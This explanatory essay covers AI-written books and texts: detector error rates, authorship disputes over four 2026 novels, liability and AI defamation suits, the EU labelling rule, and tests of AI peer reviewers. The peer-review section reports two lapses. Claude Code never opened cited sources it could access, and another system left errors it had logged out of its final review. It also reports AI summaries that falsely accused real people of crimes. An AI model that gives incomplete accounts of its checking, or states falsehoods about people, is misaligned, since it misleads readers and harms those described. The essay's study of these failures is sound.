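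The longer a book is, the more likely a detector is to flag some of it wrongly. Suppose a detector checks an 80,000-word novel in 200 passages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written passages at random. A novel written entirely by a person would have two flagged passages on average and an 87% chance of at least one. A publisher that treated any flag as a breach of contract would accuse most authors who wrote their own books. If it acted only when a quarter of the book was flagged, random errors would almost never lead to an accusation. But errors may not be random. If something in an author's style triggers false flags, the detector may flag the whole book.

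### Why the same flag can mean different things

How far a publisher should trust a detector's flag depends on what share of the manuscripts it receives are AI-written. The formula from the first section gives the share of flagged manuscripts that are AI-written if *b* is the share of all manuscripts that are AI-written, *s* is the share of those that the detector flags, and *u* is the share of human-written manuscripts that it flags by mistake.

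The table shows how 1,000 manuscripts would be sorted by a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI-written manuscripts and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones.

| Manuscripts written by AI | AI-written and flagged | Human-written and flagged | Share of flagged authors who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 5 | 1% |
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 9% |
| 2% | 18 | 10 | 35% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a flag is close to conclusive in the first row and leaves a lot of doubt in the last. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human manuscripts, the human-written share of flagged manuscripts in the last row would fall to about 5%. Developers therefore gain more by reducing false positives than by catching the remaining 10% of AI manuscripts.

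Even a small share of wrong flags can affect many writers. With a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written work, a literary agency that received 15,000 submissions a year, 2% of them AI-written, would wrongly flag 147 a year. A shop with 300,000 new e-books a month, half of them written by people, would wrongly flag about 1,500 a month, although 99% of its flags would be right. An agency could reread the flagged manuscripts, but a shop would probably have to automate the decision and leave authors to appeal.

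How much a flag means also depends on why the manuscript was tested. If an editor tests a book because its chapters contradict one another in ways the author can't explain, a flag adds to an already strong case. A book tested because it is famous has no such evidence against it. A prize jury that ran this imaginary detector on sixteen novels, all written by people, would have a 15% chance of flagging at least one.

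### Certifying that a person wrote it

A publisher can ask an author to vouch that a person wrote the book, instead of trying to detect machine writing. The Authors Guild began its "Human Authored" certification for members in January 2025, and in 2026 opened it to anyone whose book is published in the United States. It also planned to sell certifications to publishers in bulk. Authors sign an agreement that the text contains at most a trivial amount of AI-generated material, and the Guild gives each book a registration number that readers can look up. Authors who aren't members pay $10 a title and prove their identity through an outside company.

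The Guild's standard is stricter than Amazon's.

| Use of AI | Amazon KDP | "Human Authored" |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and single words | No need to declare | Acceptable |
| Brainstorming, with the author writing the text | No need to declare | Acceptable only at a very high level |
| Developing characters and plot | No need to declare | Against the spirit of the mark |
| Rewriting the author's own sentences | Probably no need to declare | Not eligible |
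| Drafting text that the author then edits | Must declare | Not eligible |

The Guild doesn't vet the books. It says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI text, but it may buy detection software if it finds a dependable product. The writer in Fortune calls this an honor system. The Guild objects that the warranties in a book contract work the same way and nobody would call those an honor system. It also says that anyone who misuses the mark risks a trademark infringement claim and substantial damages. That threat probably deters an established author with a name and savings to lose. It is weaker against someone with 21 pen names, though the identity check and a yearly limit on titles make mass registration harder.

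Records of the writing process are stronger evidence than a signature. Some software logs a document as it grows, including which parts the author typed and which they pasted in. A log showing 80,000 words added over eight months, with false starts and deleted scenes, would be hard to fake quickly. But it shows only that somebody typed the words. An author could retype a chatbot's text from another screen, and could have a model invent the false starts too. Logs also don't help authors who didn't know they would need one.

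### Four disputed novels

In 2026, publishers, agents and a prize jury abandoned several novels after accusations of AI use. The evidence differed greatly from case to case, and each author denied the accusation.

Hachette dropped *Shy Girl*, a horror novel, after an outside analysis attributed most of its text to AI, as Chakrabarty and colleagues mention. Its author, Mia Ballard, denied using AI to write it and told *The New York Times* that an acquaintance hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had used it. Software that analyzes only the finished text may find AI wording, but it can't determine whether the author, an editor or someone else put it there.

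Jerry Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University, lost a deal with Minotaur Books, a crime imprint of Macmillan. Foster (2026), in *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses*, gives the book's title as *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. SmarterArticles reports that the deal was worth $2.4 million for two books and followed an auction with fourteen bidders. His agents withdrew the manuscript on 29 July. One of them, Marc Gerald, said the agency had asked Falade about AI while selling the book and could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed.

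Falade says the story, characters, structure and voice are his own, and that he has time-stamped drafts, notes and dated WhatsApp messages showing how the book developed. He acknowledges running a language model on his own computer for research, including on the chemistry of disposing of a body. He says there was a "troubling assumption" that a Black writer's successful work could not be their own.

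The agency had not used a detector, because it at first found his explanation convincing. Some trade publications tested the manuscript with Pangram, and by Falade's account a journalist put it through a detector without asking him. The resulting report recorded 46 em dashes and 18 sentences built on the pattern "not X, but Y". Those counts mean little unless we know how often the same devices appear in comparable novels written by people. The agents' stated reason was that they could no longer vouch for how the book was written, which is different from finding that a machine wrote it.

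The most public dispute concerned *C'était ça ou mourir* by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. It was one of sixteen novels on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize. An anonymous account on X accused Orélien of writing almost all of it with AI, and others then circulated a Pangram analysis, according to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026). Pangram's maker had no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that its statistical method carried some uncertainty.

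On 25 September the Académie Goncourt removed Thélyson Orélien's novel from its prize selection, saying the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI. The academy cited several analyses by researchers and journalists, as well as plagiarism allegations about Orélien's earlier work (Glorieux, 2026, *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations*). It said it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize and of the academy itself (Agence France-Presse, 2026, *L’Académie Goncourt retire le roman de Thélyson Orélien de sa sélection*).

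Orélien's Canadian publisher, Boréal, suspended promotion but at first went on selling the novel. Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026) adds that Orélien denied using AI in it but admitted plagiarising passages in a 2012 short story and a 2013 opinion piece. The admission hurt his credibility, but it isn't evidence that a model wrote the novel. Entangled Text's *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written* (2026) reports that a few days later he stopped compiling evidence that he had written it without AI. People may give up on this because they have no evidence, or because they are ill or exhausted. Orélien had told the Canadian Press in September that he was focusing on his health.

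Boréal then broke with him. Press accounts of its reasons differ. Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026) reports that the publisher acknowledged AI was used to write the novel. Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026) reports more cautiously that an outside analysis found traces of AI-related markers in the metadata (the hidden record of how software made or changed a file) of certain files, but that Boréal could not establish exactly how AI had been used and said there might never be a definitive answer. Metadata can show that a tool processed a file without showing whether it wrote a chapter or corrected some commas.

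RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026) reports that Orélien kept insisting he had written the book himself. Rowohlt, his German publisher, nevertheless cancelled an edition due in spring 2027, citing undisclosed use of AI.

Less is public about *Wild Horse Country*. Its author, Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, denied using AI after reports that her agent had dropped the novel. She said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove she wrote it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

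In the Falade case, and at Boréal, the business relationship ended without a public finding of how the book was written. This shifts the burden of proof onto authors. An agent or publisher can stop working with someone without proving anything, and a company about to spend $2.4 million can reasonably refuse to go ahead while in doubt. But outsiders can't tell whether a machine wrote the book or its agents just couldn't vouch for it, so an innocent author may be harmed almost as much as a guilty one. A publisher could reduce that harm by stating its rules at the start, collecting drafts before it makes an offer, and letting the author answer any detector result before anyone announces it.

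### Does it matter who wrote the book?

Publishers have good reasons, unrelated to truth, to care whether a person wrote a book. American copyright protects only human authorship. The US Copyright Office published guidance on this in March 2023, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which left in place a ruling that a copyrighted work must have a human author. A publisher that buys a machine-written novel may therefore be unable to stop others from copying it. Human authors also care because AI books may be taking some of their sales, and some readers want stories written by people. The Goncourt academy said it wanted to promote literature written by women and men, which is a legitimate aim for a prize even if a machine's novel were better.

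Jane Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, would rather treat authors as professionals who choose their own tools, then "judge based on output, not process". That suits novels, where factual accuracy hardly matters, and all four disputes were about novels. Readers of health guides are less able to judge the output, so it would help if knowing who wrote a guide also showed whether its advice was sound.

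Detecting machine-written books might help a little. Suppose a shop has 100 guides written by people, 40 of them sound, and 100 written by machines, 20 of them sound. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. A perfect detector that removed every machine-written guide would raise the share of sound guides from 30% to 40%, but it would also remove 20 sound guides and leave 60 unsound ones on sale. A fact-checker who passed 80% of sound guides and 20% of unsound ones, without knowing who wrote them, would raise the share to 63% and keep 48 of the 60 sound guides. If machines improved until 40 of their guides were sound, removing them would not raise the share, but the fact-checker would still help.

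The best argument for judging a book's reliability by whether a person wrote it is that this saves time. A shop with a perfect detector could scan a book in seconds, while a proper fact-check of a nonfiction book takes about 200 hours. But the shortcut works only while machine-written guides are worse than human ones, and somebody would have to keep checking facts to know whether they still were.

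Amazon's rules make little use of either approach. Its guidelines have headings for illegal, offensive, AI-generated, disappointing and public-domain content, but none for factual accuracy. An author who declares that a mushroom guide is AI-written complies with the AI rule even if the guide confuses an edible species with a poisonous one.

Collecting evidence of authorship could still make books more reliable if publishers asked for research and notes. Mertens says she has her research and Falade says he has his notes, which is much the same material that fact-checkers at *The New Yorker* start from. A publisher that demanded an author's notes only to rule out AI could, with some extra reading, also look up the sources in them.

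## Who answers for an AI-generated text that is wrong?

Checking every text before publication is expensive, so a society could instead let people publish what they like and make them pay for the harm their errors cause. A publisher who expected to pay would have a reason to check. How well this works depends on who can sue, whether they can find a defendant able to pay, and which errors the law covers. American judges have long refused to make publishers pay for bad advice, though they do award damages for libel.

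### The poisoned mushroom hunters

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which of the mushrooms they picked were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which sold the book in the United States, claiming that the book misled readers about the deadliest species. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991).

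One of the readers' claims was product liability, under which the maker of a defective tyre pays for an injury even if it took every care. Judge Joseph Sneed answered that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas are not. The readers offered to limit the rule to books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but Sneed saw no clear way to separate those from other "how to" books. The readers also pointed out that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but Sneed compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use one.

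They also claimed negligence, which requires a duty to take care. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. He cited similar rulings against a nursing student who treated herself with a remedy from a textbook, and against the family of a reader who died after following a diet book. He feared that if people had to pay for every mistaken idea, fewer would share ideas.

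Sneed would not even require publishers to warn readers that they hadn't checked the text, since nobody was entitled to assume that they had. A publisher could voluntarily take on a duty to check, as *Good Housekeeping* had done in an earlier case by examining a product and giving it a seal of guarantee. So a publisher that printed "fact-checked" on its covers might take on a legal risk that careless rivals avoid.

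In 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned foragers about mushroom guides on Amazon that seemed to be the work of AI. *The Guardian* had samples tested with detection software, which rated them as machine-written. A reader poisoned by one of these guides would probably lose a suit against Amazon, as the mushroom hunters lost theirs against Putnam. Putnam had bought finished copies of their guide from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it. The reader could still sue the author, but the author might be using a pen name and be unable to pay damages.

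### When would liability make anyone check?

If the court in *Winter* had held the publisher liable, a $12,000 fact-check might have been worth buying. Say it cut the chance of an injured reader winning $2 million from 1% to 0.2%. These chances are invented, but with them the check would save the publisher $16,000 on average. A self-publisher with only $5,000 to lose would save $40. In general, the threat of a lawsuit works best on companies with money.

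Publishers sometimes answer for a dangerous book without a court order. Rodale Books withdrew *Tales from a Forager's Kitchen* in 2018 after readers objected to recipes with ingredients such as raw morels, which can cause vomiting, according to Food Ingredients First's *"Poisonous" foraging* (2018). Rodale had a reputation to protect, but it acted only after the book was on sale.

### When the error is about a person

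Libel law protects the person a text describes, and a publisher can be liable for words somebody else wrote. In the United States, since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public figure who sues has had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to show only carelessness.

Online services have a further defence in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), under which they are not treated as the publishers of information that somebody else provides. It would probably protect Amazon if a KDP author libelled someone in an e-book. But a company whose model writes an answer has a much weaker claim that the words came from somebody else. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), in which the law professor Eugene Volokh discusses this point, treats section 230 as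 no protection for AI-generated content.

The most closely watched of these suits is *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), in the Delaware Superior Court. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools generated about him in 2025, including that he had been convicted of assault and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not contend that any of them is true. It asked a judge to dismiss the suit without relying on section 230, arguing instead that Starbuck had not shown who read the statements, what damage they did, or that anyone at Google acted with malice.

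On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams let Starbuck's case against Google go ahead. Her ruling is little indication of who will win, because at this stage a claim in Delaware only has to be possible. Starbuck got his figure for how many people saw falsehoods about him, 2,843,917, from Google's chatbot. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a machine that he accuses of constantly making things up. Adams replied that the chatbot might have been right about the figure.

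OpenAI won the leading earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT's answers might be wrong, and Judge Adams found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the claim as fact. Walters argued that OpenAI knew its product invented things, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

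The main difficulty with using libel law to make AI companies check their output is that a public figure has to prove malice. That means showing what the people responsible for a publication were thinking, and usually nobody at the company has seen the answer. Starbuck's best reply is that he warned Google. He posted complaints on X in 2023 and 2024, and Google's lawyers received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements.

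James Keene, who says he is a former FBI operative, makes a similar argument in a federal court in Illinois. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, called him a convicted murderer in May 2025. He says Google apologised privately, but that new Overviews were still making false claims about him in September 2026. A judge let part of his suit proceed that month. If these suits succeed because the companies had been warned, AI companies will have a reason to correct errors about people who complain, but much less reason to check what their systems write about everyone else.

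Disclaimers could weaken even that incentive. Mealey's *Google* (2026) reports that Google told the Illinois court that ordinary users would not believe its Overviews conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers attached to them. If judges accept this argument, a disclaimer could protect a company that does not check its text at all.

The Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric has evidence that some people believe such answers. Customers cancelled contracts after Google searches told them that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). There had been no such lawsuit. Wolf River tried to correct the results with Google's tools, failed, and sued in March 2025. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* counted at least six American suits over AI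 defamation in two years. As a local business, Wolf River may not have to prove malice, and lost contracts are easier to value than a damaged reputation. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who also reports a concrete loss, sued Google after an AI summary called him a sex offender and a concert was cancelled, according to OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation* (2026).

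The Munich Regional Court went further on 28 May 2026, when it ordered Google to stop repeating false claims in its AI Overviews that two publishing companies were involved in scams. German law had long shielded Google from liability for what its search results link to. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026), the judges refused that protection here because Overviews use their own words and contain claims found in no source, and because victims would otherwise have no remedy. Google could pay up to €250,000 for each violation. The court also rejected Google's argument that people can check the answers for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The order is temporary, and *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported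 that Google was set to appeal.

Libel law does nothing for the mushroom hunter. A guide that calls a death cap edible defames nobody.

### Europe's rule: review it or label it

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act has covered some of the texts that libel law misses. Anyone who uses AI professionally to produce text that informs the public on matters of public interest must tell readers that it is AI-generated, unless the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Because a reviewed text needs no label, readers who see one can infer that probably nobody competent has checked the text. The label is therefore close to the warning that Judge Sneed refused to require.

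The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, explain what counts as review. The Commission says that somebody who knows the subject must make a "deliberate examination of the substance", which includes checking the facts. Alternatively, an editor with the power to change or reject the text can control it on grounds of substance. Correcting the grammar, having an editorial policy or running the text through another AI system is not enough. If anyone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

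The table uses the Commission's own examples.

| AI-generated text | Must carry a label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper summary of an article, under the editor-in-chief's control | No | The newspaper takes responsibility |
| Public safety warning that an official approved | No | The agency takes responsibility |
| Articles on EU policy that nobody reviewed | Yes | No review |
| Articles that another AI reviewed and a person checked for grammar | Yes | The human check was superficial |
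| Self-published climate book that nobody competent reviewed | Yes | No review |
| Fantasy novel | No | Not about a matter of public interest |
| News summary that a chatbot gives one user | No | Not published |

Publishers can show that they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in June 2026. Those that don't sign have to explain their own methods and may get more requests for information.

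This standard is stricter than the one most book publishers apply to human authors. If Penguin published an AI-drafted memoir on a matter of public interest after only a legal read and the author's contractual promise of accuracy, it would have to label the book, but it would not have to label an identical memoir written by a person.

### What a missing label tells a reader

Readers can't infer from a missing label that a person wrote the text or that an editor checked it, because unchecked human writing needs no label and some publishers will ignore the rule. Suppose people write 500 health guides and AI writes another 500, and somebody competent checks 100 in each group. The table shows how the share of unlabeled guides that were checked would depend on how many publishers of unchecked AI guides obeyed the rule.

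| Share who obey | Labelled guides | Unlabelled guides | Checked guides among the unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| One in ten | 40 | 960 | 200 (21%) |
| Half | 200 | 800 | 200 (25%) |
| Everybody | 400 | 600 | 200 (33%) |

In this hypothetical market, two-thirds of the unlabelled guides would be unchecked even if every publisher followed the rule. The presence of a label tells readers more than its absence, because a publisher who uses it properly is admitting that nobody competent reviewed the text. That admission also gives publishers a reason to leave the label off.

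### Could review become a formality?

A publisher can avoid the label by paying for a real check or by claiming to have done one. Claiming is much cheaper, since an editor can skim the manuscript in an afternoon and sign a form. The Commission does not accept cursory approval, but it may be hard to tell afterwards whether an editor who reported no errors had read the manuscript carefully.

Even an honest review can miss many errors. Academic peer review, one of the Commission's examples of human review, did poorly in the experiments with planted errors. The guidelines also don't require the reviewer to be someone other than the person who prompted the model. A mycologist could apparently draft a guide with AI, check it herself and publish it without a label. She might check it very well, but fact-checkers insist on a second person because writers tend to overlook their own mistakes.

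To prove a breach, the national authorities that enforce the rule would have to show that AI generated the text and that nobody reviewed it properly. AI companies must now put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, and the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December 2026. These marks could help establish whether AI generated a text, which detectors can't always do, but they can't show what an editor did later. For that, an inspector would need the reviewer's notes, queries to sources or corrected drafts. A publisher that kept these could defend itself easily, so the rule may at least encourage record-keeping.

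The Commission also says publishers should make the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. This could be the most useful part of the rule for readers, because it gives them somebody to complain to. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can also complain to the authorities. But complaints depend on readers noticing that something is wrong, which readers of health guides often can't do.

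### Fines, and texts the rule doesn't cover

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small businesses. A publisher with a turnover of €1 billion therefore risks up to €30 million. A one-person business that earns €20,000 a year from AI-written guides risks at most €600, so a fine, like a lawsuit, is a weak deterrent for the smallest publishers.

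The rule applies to people outside the EU if they expect their text to reach readers there. But it doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, and texts published before 2 August 2026 need no label, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rule is also limited to matters of public interest, a loose category that includes public health and consumer safety. A mushroom guide would therefore probably need a label unless somebody competent had reviewed it, but a travel guide might not need one, however many mistakes it contained.

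Shops and platforms that only distribute other people's AI text have no duty to label it, though the Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve existing labels. Amazon could show European readers its authors' AI declarations, but Article 50(4) doesn't require it to.

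## Can checks after publication, or checks by machines, do an editor's work?

Lawsuits and labels do little to make the smallest publishers check their texts, and a proper check by a person can cost thousands of dollars a book. The two cheaper options left are to publish freely and let readers sort good texts from bad afterwards, or to have software do the checking. Both already happen, and how well they work depends on the kind of claim and on who still reads it.

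### The case for publishing first

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Scientists would decide for themselves when a paper was ready and post it on a public archive such as arXiv, so no editor could keep it from readers. Colleagues could comment, and authors could post corrected versions. Journals would still review papers after they were posted, and gather the good ones into collections.

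The two philosophers judge the idea by how much knowledge science would produce and how quickly. Reviewing takes time that scientists could spend on research, so the philosophers look for evidence that it improves the research, and find little. They expect abolition to speed up the sharing of results, save libraries money and limit editors' power. They expect little change in how well science detects fraud, avoids fads or sorts papers by merit. They find too little evidence to decide what outsiders would lose without the "peer-reviewed" guarantee, or whether unknown scientists would still find readers.

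No item on the list clearly favours the present system, so Heesen and Bright conclude that abolishing review before publication is better however one weighs the items. Their argument fails if evidence ever settles one of the open questions in favour of review. The question about outsiders matters most for AI-generated text. Researchers in parts of mathematics and physics already treat a paper on arXiv as published, and this works well, but most people who read those papers can judge them, while someone with back pain who finds a fluent preprint about a treatment usually can't.

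A published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that Heesen and Bright leave out the cost of changing the system and some ways review before publication avoids bias. As the first section described, Desmond expects citation counts or search rankings to take the editors' place. Bright and Heesen have themselves described how, among people who publish opinions, those with many followers gain more most easily.

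Desmond's objection doesn't quite answer their argument, though. He asks which system is more open, inclusive and democratic, and deliberately leaves aside which one produces more knowledge. Publishing first could speed up science and still give more influence to people who are already famous.

### Who finds the errors?

Checking after publication works only if somebody who knows the subject reads the text, notices the error and reports it. Suppose each expert reader has a 2% chance of noticing and reporting an error. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87% if the text has 100 expert readers, but 10% if it has five.

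Suppose a field's experts have time for 300 readings a month. If authors publish ten articles, each gets 30 readings, and its error has a 45% chance of coming to light. If authors publish 30 articles, the chance falls to 18%. The experts report slightly more errors in total, but about four in five articles go uncorrected. Everyone who reads an article before it is corrected also gets the wrong version.

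Checks after publication can work well when the right person does read a paper. On PREreview, a site where researchers post public reviews of preprints, one reviewer recalculated an error rate in a paper that tested seven AI tools. The paper gave the rate as 2.9%, but the reviewer got 4.08%, or two failures out of 49. Anyone who finds the review can repeat the calculation.

But known errors often go uncorrected. R&D World reports an analysis that found 2,810 papers with fabricated references, including 28 clinical trial studies and 79 systematic reviews, which doctors' guidelines may rely on. Journals had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the flagged papers, and never because of the references. Newspapers had corrected about 2% of their flawed stories, but many of those errors were open to argument, whereas anyone can check whether a reference exists.

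### Filtering text that is already public

Wikipedia is the best-known example of publishing first and checking afterwards. Anyone can add to it, and volunteers read new articles and recent changes and remove what breaks the rules. One of its main rules is that readers must be able to check claims in a reliable published source. The volunteers mostly count a source as reliable if it has a reputation for checking facts, so Wikipedia depends on the judgement of gatekeepers elsewhere. In a comparison *Nature* published in 2005, specialists found about four inaccuracies per science article in Wikipedia and about three in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which disputed the method.

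Deleting a Wikipedia article usually takes a week of discussion, far longer than a chatbot needs to write one. In August 2025 volunteers on the English edition agreed that administrators could delete some machine-written articles at once. The rule covers pages with signs that nobody reviewed them, such as a sentence addressed to the chatbot's user or references to works that don't exist. Like arXiv's similar rule, it catches only careless authors. For other articles, volunteers have to open the sources and compare them with the text.

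The biology journal eLife adopted something close to Heesen and Bright's proposal in 2023. Its editors still choose which papers to send to reviewers, but they no longer accept or reject papers after review. eLife publishes each reviewed paper with the reviews and a short assessment, which rates the strength of the evidence on a fixed scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional". This tells readers more than the label "peer-reviewed" does. But reviewers have to read just as much as before, so the change does nothing about the shortage of reviewers.

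eLife also lost its impact factor, a score based on how often researchers cite a journal. Clarivate, the company that calculates it, would not fully index a journal that published papers whatever its reviewers concluded. Sever (2023), in *Biomedical publishing*, describes how impact factors and journal names became widely used substitutes for judging articles and the scientists who write them. Authors who need to impress a hiring committee therefore have a reason to avoid a journal without one, even if its reviews are more informative.

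Libraries choose from books that are already on sale. A librarian who licenses e-books one at a time, guided by reviews and publishers' names, is unlikely to pick a diet guide written by a chatbot. But when a library subscribes to a ready-made catalogue, the supplier does most of the selecting. Hoopla, for example, gives a library's users a large catalogue and bills the library for each loan. After the news site 404 Media reported in February 2025 that this catalogue contained AI-written books, Hoopla said it would tighten its rules.

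Search engines filter far more text than any library could. Since March 2024 Google's spam rules have covered "scaled content abuse", meaning large numbers of pages produced mainly to manipulate search rankings, whether by a person or a machine. By Google's own measure, its changes that spring cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. Software does most of the filtering, so it can keep up with the volume, but it relies on signs of usefulness and reputation, so a clear, original page that is wrong about mushrooms may pass.

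LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI, is small enough for people to do much of the reading, and its moderators look at newcomers' first posts. Its 2025 policy on AI writing told authors to vouch for everything they posted, leave out anything they hadn't verified, and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. A 1,000-word post would take at least 20 minutes, which restores a little of the effort that used to deter people. The moderators can't time anyone, so they have to judge the post instead, and that takes expert attention too.

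### What a machine can settle

In mathematics, software can check an argument so thoroughly that readers don't need to trust the author. The author writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. A language model can make a thousand wrong attempts before it finds a valid proof, because the program rejects the wrong ones. In the filter formula from the first section, *u*, the share of unsound texts that get through, is close to zero here.

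People still have to check that the formal statement means what the author says it means. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a theorem stated with careless subtraction can have a correct proof and still not mean what its author intended. But checking a page of definitions takes far less time than checking a hundred pages of proof.

Most texts make claims that can't be expressed in a formal language, and software can check only some of them. It can recalculate a percentage or find out whether a cited paper exists, but a person or an AI system has to read the paper to judge whether it supports the claim. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI systems do each of these jobs. They planted 357 errors of four kinds, from subtle to blatant, in 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning.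 They ran the papers through AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which uses several models, runs code to check numbers and must open the cited papers.

The table shows the share of planted errors that Skepthical found and the share that a single model, GPT-5.5, found with detailed instructions but no tools.

| Type of error | Skepthical, astrophysics | GPT-5.5, astrophysics | Skepthical, machine learning | GPT-5.5, machine learning |
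|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 47% | 18% | 53% | 58% |
| Numbers | 80% | 80% | 91% | 91% |
| Mathematics | 74% | 76% | 78% | 91% |
| General, such as contradictions | 82% | 73% | 84% | 84% |
| All | 71% | 61% | 77% | 81% |

Citation errors were the hardest to find because the evidence was in another document. GPT-5.5 did much better on them in machine learning, partly because more of those errors contradicted common knowledge in the field, and partly because the models seem to know that literature better. Opening the sources gave Skepthical a large advantage in astrophysics but none in machine learning.

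A system with access to sources may not use them. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent, had the same instructions as Skepthical and could download papers from arXiv, but its logs for the astrophysics papers show that it never opened a cited paper. Even Skepthical missed many citation errors because it hadn't chosen to check the relevant claim. A checker at *The New Yorker*, by contrast, goes through nearly every statement.

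Zubeldia's team released its data, but it tested only 30 papers and was comparing rival systems with its own. Language models inserted the errors, and a panel of three language models judged whether each review had found them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted the astrophysics errors, was one of the three judges, and settled the uncertain cases alone. A person checked the panel's decisions for only one paper.

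### Why the detection rates differ so much

Other tests give very different figures, partly because the models differ. With the same one-sentence prompt, three leading models in Zubeldia's astrophysics test found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors. Two small models trained to review papers found less than 3%. One came from *PaperAudit-Bench* (2026), which had reported competitive results for its small models on its own test.

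In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in papers submitted to ICLR and gave the papers to two older models whose weights are public. The models found 12% of the errors, and 22% when told to cross-check the text. They found fewer when they were also given the figures. When they received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had never seen.

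The kind of error also matters. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers, each with one planted error that changed a finding, result or conclusion. The best system caught 27% of the errors, and three others caught 15% to 21%. Some of *ProReviewer*'s misses were errors that the system had noted in its working log but left out of the review.

Earlier experiments found that human reviewers also miss most planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) mentions one in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The tests used different papers and errors, so the percentages can't be used to rank people against machines. But a system that finds 80% of numerical errors would be a useful aid to a reviewer who spends under two hours on a paper, especially as Skepthical costs about $2.41 a paper and takes 24 minutes.

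### Can a system that finds faults choose papers?

Almost every paper has faults, so an editor can't reject all the papers that an AI system criticises. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 astrophysics papers in their original form, about seven per paper. The team's judges considered only about 3% of the objections clearly false. An editor needs to know which objections would overturn a paper's result.

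In 2025 the American conference AAAI tested AI reviews by adding one, labelled as such, to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. The reviews took under a day and cost less than a dollar a paper. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, also tested the system on 783 planted flaws. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. The system worked in stages, and the stage that assessed a paper's significance found 53% of the flaws in that category. Only 45% appeared in the final review, so a process with more stages can also lose flaws it has already found.

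In a survey, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews better than the human ones at spotting technical errors and raising new points, but rated them worse for dwelling on minor issues. The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. About half of the reviewers and committee members who answered thought the AI had missed something a person would probably have caught, and 14% said it had changed their evaluation. People chose whether to answer, so enthusiasts and critics may both be overrepresented.

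AI reviewers have tended to be generous. Alharbi had two models score papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected. The models gave them an average of at least 7 out of 10, while people gave them 3.4. At a surgical journal, human reviewers recommended rejecting 68% of 22 manuscripts, while four models recommended rejecting between 0% and 9%.

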